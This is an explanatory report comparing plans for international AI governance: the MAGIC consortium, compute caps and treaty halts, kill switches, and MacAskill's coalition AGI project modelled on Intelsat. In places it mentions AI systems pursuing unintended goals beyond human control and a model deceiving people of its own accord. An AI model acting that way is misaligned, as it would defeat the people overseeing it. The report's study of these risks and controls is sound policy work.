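# AI safety plans that give the decisive role to an international authority

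## What these plans have in common and how to read them

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers and campaigners published a number of plans for managing the arrival of very powerful AI, some of which give the decisive role to an international body. Depending on the plan, that body is the only organisation allowed to build advanced AI, enforces a worldwide halt, or licenses the computing power that advanced AI needs. The plans concern two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across all kinds of cognitive work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. The plans are meant to prevent such a system from pursuing goals its makers never intended, with people unable to take back control, and to prevent anyone from using it to do enormous harm.

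Experts disagree about how likely this is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Anyone who thinks the chance of such an outcome is near zero will find most of these plans disproportionate.

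### Why nobody wants to stop alone

A company can stop work on its next model if it thinks the model may be dangerous, but if its rivals carry on, a developer that worries less about the danger will create it a little later. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

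People inside the companies now describe their position in much the same way. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition calls on the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that a single lab could pause tomorrow, but argues that this would mainly change who is in front.

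Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A lab gains by continuing in either case, because it takes the lead if its rival stops and avoids falling behind if its rival continues. So both labs keep racing, though both would prefer a joint stop. Promises to stop do not help much, because each lab still has the same reason to continue after making one. Something outside the two labs has to change what each stands to gain.

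It is less clear that the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma. The Institute for Law & AI compares it to a footrace with a special prize for the winner and a special punishment for the loser. Two evenly matched runners should want to cancel such a race together, because each has a real chance of losing. On this view, a state is willing to stop if the other does too, but is held back by doubt about whether the other will. An international body would then mainly need verification, the methods by which parties check that others keep an agreement, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would also need to punish violations. Anthropic's essay shows signs of both situations. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, but warns that whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead. The footrace argument also assumes that the states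 are roughly even, since a government that feels sure of winning has little reason to call off the race.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds two practical reasons for going beyond national law. The supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, so compliance checks must too, and the harm from an AI system is not confined to the country that allowed it.

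### The exit, and two ways to reach it

In this report, "exit" means the end of the period in which advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The world might reach the exit by building advanced AI safely, or by preventing anyone from building dangerous AI for as long as the danger lasts.

Building superintelligence safely depends on solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, while preventing it depends on monitoring everyone for a very long time. In OpenAI's short post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued against prevention. Because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of builders keeps rising, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody, including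 an international standards body, knows how to align such a system, so building it early is riskier than trying to prevent it. They are willing to accept a good deal of monitoring to prevent it. The two sides disagree more about how soon anyone could build superintelligence safely than about how intrusive prevention would be.

One route can also lead into the other. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), favours a global halt that might last decades, followed by cautious development. That development might happen in a single scientific project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but the agenda largely leaves planning for this stage until later. Such a halt has to last only until somebody can build advanced AI safely, though nobody can say when that will be.

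The plans surveyed here all give the decisive role to an international authority, meaning a body that states create by agreement and that can make binding decisions about AI development. An advisory panel does not qualify. By contrast, a strategy that relies on one leading company leaves the decisive choices to its chief executive and board, and trusts them to stay ahead and use the lead well. A strategy that relies on one leading state has that state, usually the United States, win the race and set the terms for everyone else. Under deterrence, rival states keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The boundaries between these strategies are not always sharp. Anthropic, for instance, has argued that democracies must lead in AI development and can then shape its rules. If a group of democracies formally pooled its AGI work under a common body, the arrangement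 would fall somewhere between a leading bloc and an international authority.

### Why the plans start with chips

Developers produce a modern AI model in a training run, a long automated process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The run uses compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP involves a million billion billion steps, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as many. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

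Several authors measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations per second. If it spent half its capacity on useful work, a single H100 would need about 64 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen would need four years, and a thousand would need a little over three weeks. Frontier developers use many thousands. Sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so a thousand would cost about $30 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

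Chips are therefore the usual point of control. Scholefield and colleagues, quoting earlier research, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find a building full of chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and officials can count them. Few firms make chips, so a government needs only those few to cooperate. Software is far harder to police. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), António Guterres observed that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace.

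Most proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute in FLOP above which a rule applies, but they don't agree on the level. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

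Wherever it is set, the threshold is a proxy for danger that goes out of date. More compute tends to bring more capability, but so do better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that needs a thousand chips today would need about four in five years, too few for inspectors to find by looking for large buildings. OpenAI's worry about falling costs was therefore fair. An authority that controls only chips has to keep lowering its threshold, restrict research into better algorithms as well, or reach the exit before its control weakens.

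### Three families of plan

In the first family, states create one joint laboratory and forbid advanced AI development everywhere else. The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023, is an example. Such a plan would end the race by leaving only one developer. It would also concentrate the danger, because the outcome would depend on whether that laboratory can build advanced AI safely and whether its member states can stop everyone else from building it.

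In a treaty halt, states agree to a moratorium, a ban that lasts until stated conditions hold or the parties lift it, and the authority watches for violations. No laboratory has special privileges, at least at first. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement is one such plan. The main danger of a treaty halt is breakout, in which a state stops observing the limits, openly or in secret, and races to build a dangerous system before others can respond.

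International compute licensing lets many developers keep working, but they need permission for large training runs or large stocks of chips, and the authority can refuse or attach conditions. In one respect it requires the most from the authority, though it looks like the mildest option, because the authority has to tell safe projects from dangerous ones. The tests for this are weak. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

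Plans often combine the three families, so a family name describes a plan's main emphasis. For example, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge in the same review reserves models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and bans any above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP outright.

### From OpenAI's 2023 proposal to 2026

The idea of giving control of a dangerous technology to an international authority is older than AI. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have put atomic energy under such an authority. OpenAI made an early and prominent call for a similar body for superintelligence in a post of 22 May 2023, writing that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" in time. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, was founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and it also watches for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

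OpenAI's version would cover any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy a system, and set security requirements. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Smaller models would not need licences or audits, and national governments would still decide what an AI may say. In the same post, OpenAI suggested that major governments might set up a joint project to absorb many of the existing efforts, or that everyone might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The post therefore contains early versions of both the single developer and the regulator of compute, along with an argument against halting development.

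Three weeks later Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that "only member states can create it", according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). In July he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity, and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. These institutions are very different; the climate panel, for example, assesses research and does not carry out inspections. Guterres supported a new body but left open whether it would be able to tell a state or a company to stop.

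OpenAI's leaders have repeatedly raised the idea of an international authority. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. The following month Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identified enforcement as the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside data centres.

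### Five questions for every plan

Five questions make these plans comparable, and OpenAI's 2023 post, being short, is a good place to try them out.

An authority that can only inspect projects is much weaker than one that can forbid them, and one that is the only body allowed to build is stronger still. The OpenAI proposal lists inspections, audits, tests and restrictions on deployment. It does not list a power to forbid a training run, though a yearly limit on capability growth would presumably require one.

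By when must the international authority be working? The 2023 post says "eventually", but also that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Anthropic's essay notes that earlier verification regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build. An author who relies on a new treaty has to explain how it would be set up faster, or what would contain the danger in the meantime.

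The 2023 post does not explain how the authority would compel those who refuse, and the IAEA is a discouraging precedent. North Korea left the agency in 1994, as Quartz recalled when it covered OpenAI's proposal. Later authors turn to export controls on chips, economic sanctions and, if those fail, measures to disrupt the offending project. Enforcement matters because an inspector's report can stop a training run only if someone acts on it.

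Readers can ask of each plan what would end the authority's task. A joint laboratory might finish when it has built a system that its members accept as safe, and a moratorium might end when the conditions for lifting it are met. A licensing agency has no obvious end point. In every case someone has to judge whether the task is finished, perhaps while governments and companies press for an early answer. Anthropic holds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and OpenAI's post contains none of the three.

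An authority depends on its backers, the states or groups of states whose money, territory, chips or force it needs to function. Guterres's remark about member states applies to every plan in the survey, since no research institute or company can create such a body. The IAEA could carry on without North Korea, but an authority over AI could hardly do so without the United States or China, where most frontier development takes place. It would therefore have the least leverage over the two states whose compliance mattered most.

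## The Multinational AGI Consortium

In its 2023 post, OpenAI suggested a joint government project as one of several options. Five months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) based its whole plan on such a project and added a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else.

Many proposals at the time relied on auditing a model after its developer had finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this was too late, because a system might quickly gain dangerous abilities during training. They concluded that someone had to monitor the training run, with the power to abort it, and that this required a single facility, though inspectors could in principle do this in several laboratories. Their better argument for a single facility is that safer systems are likely to be less capable at first, so unsafe ones will outcompete them in a competitive market.

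The consortium has four defining features. It is exclusive, meaning nobody else may build advanced AI; safety-focused, putting safe design ahead of speed; secure, as well protected as the world's most closely guarded sites; and collective, with member states supporting it and sharing what it produces.

### Stopping everyone else

Each member state would outlaw training runs above a certain size outside MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and describe a scheme with two thresholds. A developer could exceed the lower "Frontier Threshold" but would face closer monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by its national government. States would prohibit runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" by default.

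Governments would enforce the ban through cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of their customers' training runs for business reasons. That seems optimistic. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but the customer could split a run between providers, and companies such as Google and xAI train models in their own data centres. Members would also have to verify each other's enforcement. The paper offers little on how they would do this beyond a comparison with proposals for an "IAEA for AI", whose inspectors might need physical access to data centres.

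In the longer term, members would control the chips themselves. They would keep a "chip directory" to track AI chips, which in 2023 almost anyone could buy without registering them. They would also restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the manufacturing equipment, both to countries outside MAGIC and to members that broke the rules. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper that develops the same plan, adds diplomatic pressure, such as sanctions, on states that stay out. It also proposes an emergency "kill switch", under which officials who detected a serious danger would order a developer or cloud provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would rehearse this every few months, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. But a state that already had enough chips and was willing to accept sanctions could continue developing advanced AI.

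The suggested limit was strict even in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, about 20 times the limit, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, about 460 times. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs every month. At that rate it would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours. A government that adopted the limit today would reserve for MAGIC a scale of training that leading companies passed years ago. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss what to do with existing models above the limit.

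They admit that better algorithms will weaken the limit, and they propose lowering it over time. That may not work for long. The threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues cite is the lowest of the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), which go up to sixtyfold. At the highest rate, a job that takes a thousand chips today would take about 17 in a year.

However, a ban might slow this progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a new network design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both innovations help more as training runs get larger. If future innovations follow the same pattern, developers held below a compute limit would gain less from them, and the limit would stay effective for longer than the headline estimates suggest.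 The evidence is partly extrapolated, and a few breakthroughs that work at small scale would be enough to overturn this conclusion.

### Inside the laboratory

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as the largest existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. Before training a bigger model, they would try to produce the same abilities in a system that people could understand and whose limits they could prove. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

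Present models do not allow such proofs. Developers cannot predict what a model will do from its internal numbers, and some abilities are discovered only after millions of people have used it. Hausenloy and colleagues mention two alternatives. "Cognitive emulation" would imitate human-like steps of reasoning, so that the system had predictable limits. The "Open Agency" model would separate a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. They concede that there is little empirical evidence for such safer designs, and that these designs could not compete with ordinary models trained on more compute. The research programme therefore depends on the worldwide ban, and the laboratory is needed to justify that ban.

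It is also unclear what would count as proof that a system is safe. In *Taking control*, Miotti suggests that developers might have to show that they know how a system reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people of its own accord, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Miotti offers these only as illustrations and says that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety.

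Security would be strict. Researchers would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet. Anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison, and staff who left could not take up similar work elsewhere. The paper proposes a site in a neutral and stable place such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. However, the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing the project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union at the time.

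A leak from MAGIC could do unusual harm. Suppose its researchers found a way to get the abilities of a large model out of a much smaller one. This would help safety, since there is less to explain in a smaller model, but anyone who applied the method to the largest models could make them far more powerful. The paper therefore calls for staff to vet results before sharing them with outside researchers, even those from member countries. *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti's TIME article from the same year, goes further and proposes releasing breakthroughs only once MAGIC has shown them to be safe.

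Hausenloy and colleagues accept that, in exchange for this secrecy, safety research would probably progress more slowly at one central institution than across many groups trying different approaches. As a fallback, they propose fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though every extra site would also need guarding.

### What members would get

The United States and China might champion the project with a first group of supporters, but every other country would need a credible promise that it could join. A project run by a coalition of democracies, by contrast, would start without China.

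For most countries, the attraction is a share in technology they could not build themselves and some say in how it develops. The first products would come from narrow systems for particular scientific problems, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A new medicine or a scientific result costs little to share once it exists. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, these might automate a large part of the economy, and members would have to divide the profits fairly. That would take difficult bargaining, and the paper gives no formula for the division.

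Wide membership also makes security harder, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. They propose letting as many states as possible join the ban but admitting only carefully selected people to the most advanced research. Most members would then give up the right to build advanced AI in return for the results of a laboratory they could not look inside. They would have to trust both the laboratory and the larger members.

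Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state, and that governments rarely set out to create such a body. If the project could not start without a particular country, that country would have a lot of influence over the terms.

### From national bans to a treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They do sketch a route in which the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development would each impose a national moratorium. These moratoriums would form the basis of an international treaty creating MAGIC. The paper names possible champions but does not settle who would pay for the consortium or use force on its behalf.

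Miotti's *Taking control* proposes a timetable for this route. One leading country would cap training compute at home, build its own kill switch and draft a treaty. Governments would consider the draft six months after the United Kingdom's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, and most major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit. No such treaty had been signed by the end of November 2024.

Miotti and Akash Wasil had written a draft treaty for governments to start from, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It bans development above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹. *Taking control* would let companies train models between two such thresholds only if they give a regulator positive evidence of safety. Nobody knows how to pass that test, so if regulators applied it strictly at the treaty's lower threshold, they would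 in effect ban runs that a small company can easily afford. One H100 running at half capacity would reach 10²¹ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

The treaty would begin without an international authority. Parties would first report where they hold large concentrations of advanced hardware, prepare emergency plans and protect whistleblowers. They would then negotiate over a body for monitoring, enforcement and research. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so it could become law without binding any country that builds frontier AI.

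A party could also leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke notes that the United States used this kind of clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. With six months, a member that had given notice might still be bound by the limit when an outsider finished its data centre. But a longer period gives the remaining members more warning when a member wants to race.

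Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, place MAGIC in the tradition of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected, and expect MAGIC to meet some of the same obstacles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, reports that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium than in a single national project. CERN, which Miotti's TIME article presents as a precedent, is a poor guide to the politics of MAGIC. No one else has a machine like CERN's because such machines are very expensive, whereas MAGIC would have no competitors because its members had forbidden everyone else to compete.

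### Should an international laboratory be exempt?

The most serious objection to MAGIC comes from people who agree with most of its reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the book's online companion, supports a worldwide ban but rejects an exception for an international laboratory. It argues that if nobody knows how to build such a system safely, it makes no difference who is in charge, just as many alchemists working together cannot turn lead into gold any more than one can.

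On this view, any compute limit creates a dilemma. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects and will see no reason why only MAGIC may. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, MAGIC should not exceed it either. But this assumes that the danger depends only on the size of the training run. If it also depends on the developer's care, a run that would be reckless for a company in a race might be acceptable for an isolated laboratory that moves in small steps. The argument therefore depends on whether care and isolation would work. They might for a system slightly more capable than today's. But Rendall and colleagues compare controlling a hostile superintelligence to small children controlling an adult, and think the only chance of stopping it would come earlier.

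MAGIC's design partly answers this objection. Its researchers would start at a level of capability that already exists, and would have no rival to beat. Finke likewise expects that a unified project could better balance development and safety research. The rule to stop when proof fails is also meant for the alchemists' situation. If nobody ever learns how to build safe AI, a laboratory that follows this rule will never build anything dangerous.

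Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such an institute would keep the rule. Its head might have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades, while talented researchers promised a cure for cancer. They point out that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a disastrous safety test after three earlier attempts, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. Two well-known disasters cannot show how often institutions give way, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are less confident about institutions than about AI. But MAGIC would be unusually exposed to this pressure. In *Taking control*, it does the research and also sets the limit that everyone else must obey. World leaders and MAGIC's own researchers decide together whether to build more powerful systems, and those leaders would be waiting for the medicines and economic growth that had persuaded them to join.

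Even these critics want people to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but they would first invest in enhancing human intelligence. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists as an open question what conditions would make it safe to allow a secure, closely monitored AGI project during a moratorium. Miotti, who later co-wrote the longer plan *A Narrow Path*, now emphasizes prohibition. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now and not wait for another warning shot.

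## An AGI project run by a coalition of democracies

MAGIC was meant to be open to every country, but its designers said little about why the most powerful ones would join. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill instead starts with what the United States might accept and works out how much control its allies could still get.

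MacAskill uses "international project" to mean a project to develop AGI, and from there superintelligence, that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. He uses "AGI" in a stronger sense than usual, to mean AI that does essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He favours a coalition of democratic countries that includes the United States. The coalition would try to reach the exit by building superintelligence itself, with enough of a lead to slow down when the work became dangerous.

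### Why a coalition of democracies

Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation might build a better one much faster than people could, which is called an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to reach this point might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice. They want several governments in charge of such a project, so that if one turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. MacAskill adds that countries afraid of each other would insist on checks and balances from the start.

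Supporters of a coalition don't want every government in charge, because the United States would have to give up a great deal of power, and pressing it to do so might lead it to build AGI alone. They also argue that representing a hundred million people achieves most of the gain in moral diversity. Going from one ruler to that many people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of the world adds only one or two. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million inhabitants, less than a tenth of humanity, and MacAskill admits in the note that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world.

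The two also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%, which is still not negligible.

### Who would decide

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Companies and other governments could buy shares later.

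Countries vote in proportion to their shares. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% is for all countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies that buy shares get profits but no votes.

The United States has 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone, because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, including which company builds the system, what values and limits developers train into it, and when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these, but it would need five other founders to pass one. The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, so nobody else can stop them if they all agree. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) openly describes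 this as a bargain in which other countries get real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the project day to day.

Without the founders' separate vote, which MacAskill's draft treaty omits, the United States might be able to make every major decision alone. The treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes and doesn't explain how to count shares that companies own. If those shares are excluded from the total and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. This is probably an oversight in a draft that MacAskill expects to be wrong in its details, but allied negotiators would have to fix it.

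The project would also have physical safeguards. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders so that only six acting together could unlock them. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because someone has to unlock the weights to use them, and after that much depends on who controls the data centre. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own, so a government that seized the project would still have its own chips.

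### What the companies would do

Governments would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than build a new laboratory. They would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and the project would own the resulting models. Haydn Belfield's proposal for a US-led public-private partnership with allies is similar.

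Unlike MAGIC, MacAskill's project would move fast at first, which he accepts would bring AGI sooner. In exchange, its managers could later pause and resume development without a rival overtaking them, at a time when AI systems could do much of the safety research. But the plan works only if they do slow down. The project would also be expensive, since MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

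Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the compute threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit and about twice what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok-3. A hundred thousand H100s at half capacity would need nearly eight months to reach it. To train a model above the threshold, a developer needs the project's approval and must accept oversight to ensure that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research.

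The project's monopoly would be narrow, as MacAskill would bar outsiders only from large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing technologies such as engineered pathogens. Because so few companies can afford such large runs, the project could audit models during training and place its own supervisors inside the companies. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* defends the narrow monopoly on the grounds that a blanket ban would also stop useful systems, such as AI for forecasting or policy analysis, that could help governments cope with rapid change.

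The line between permitted and forbidden skills may be the plan's weak point. AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments, which are skills that companies want to sell. MacAskill also admits that someone might retrain a permitted model into a forbidden one.

### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill takes much of this design from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), which he wrote with Hadshar, describes how Intelsat began. In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a satellite system. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements, and by 1969 the network covered the globe.

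The United States started with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

The negotiators moved fast partly because they postponed the hardest questions. The United States got early control in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40%. MacAskill's treaty copies this approach and would require members to replace its interim arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

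That promise may be worth less for AGI. In the 1960s all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but a country that controls the first superintelligence may see its lead grow. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that it might then be less willing to trade away later influence. Intelsat also had no need to stop its rivals. The Soviet Union's competing network, Intersputnik, stayed small, and even a large one would not have endangered Intelsat's customers, whereas a rival AGI project could endanger everyone.

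### Why the United States might join

With the United States as a member, the project would have the leading AI companies and most of the world's AI chips. In return, the allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chipmaking equipment. They could also threaten to withhold that equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival system.

MacAskill admits that many of these threats are very unlikely today. They become more plausible if governments believe that an intelligence explosion is close. But MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to consider AI about as important as electricity or the internet, and expects that this would make the project harder to create.

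Events in 2026 give allies a stronger reason to want a vote. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts that Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access, though it later lifted the restriction. The episode suggests that Washington can deny allies a frontier model without giving them any say, which also makes it harder to imagine Washington agreeing to a shared kill switch.

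### Three alternatives

MacAskill compares the coalition with a US-only government project, regulated private companies and a global project under the United Nations, and tentatively prefers it to all three.

The main argument for a coalition over a US-only project is that allies would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. Whether they would depends on the founders' vote and the physical safeguards, since the United States controls ordinary decisions either way. MacAskill also hopes that pooled resources would give the project a larger lead. The allies' computing power would add little to that lead. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) report that the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had about 79,000. The allies' hold on the chip supply chain matters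 much more. But involving more governments would add bureaucracy and create more places from which a spy could steal a model.

The preference for a coalition project over regulated companies is harder to defend. A monopoly would reduce racing among Western developers and leave more time for safety work, but it would also concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disagrees with MacAskill and concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful on balance. Competing companies can expose each other's malpractice and have a reason to sell their best systems widely. Regulation might curb the worst effects of their competition. Several governments would constrain a single project better than one government would, but the 2024 note raises the concern that any such project could ignore its checks once it had enormous power. MacAskill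 proposes split keys and kill switches to address this, but the United States might refuse the more important of the two.

A UN-led project would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China. MacAskill ranks it lower because it seems less feasible, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. American officials kept the Intelsat negotiations out of the UN because they feared Soviet delay and equal votes for every country, which supports the point about feasibility. However, leaving China out makes an organisation easier to found but its monopoly harder to maintain.

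MacAskill calls the project feasible and desirable only "tentatively", and is more confident that someone should work out a good version in case political opinion suddenly shifts. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill reports growing hesitation, and now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. MacAskill does not currently plan to continue the work.

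### Leaving China out

MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder. China could still join later, and the plan excludes Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, from the founding group to make that easier. But even if China bought the entire 23% of votes that is on sale, the nine founders could outvote it on everything.

A country can also stay outside the project and remain in good standing if it verifiably keeps below the compute threshold and does not attack members. In return it gets cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries in good standing split 10% of the profits, half of it equally and half by population, so China would get about 0.9% if every country qualified. If a country refused these terms, members would shut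 it out of AI-related trade.

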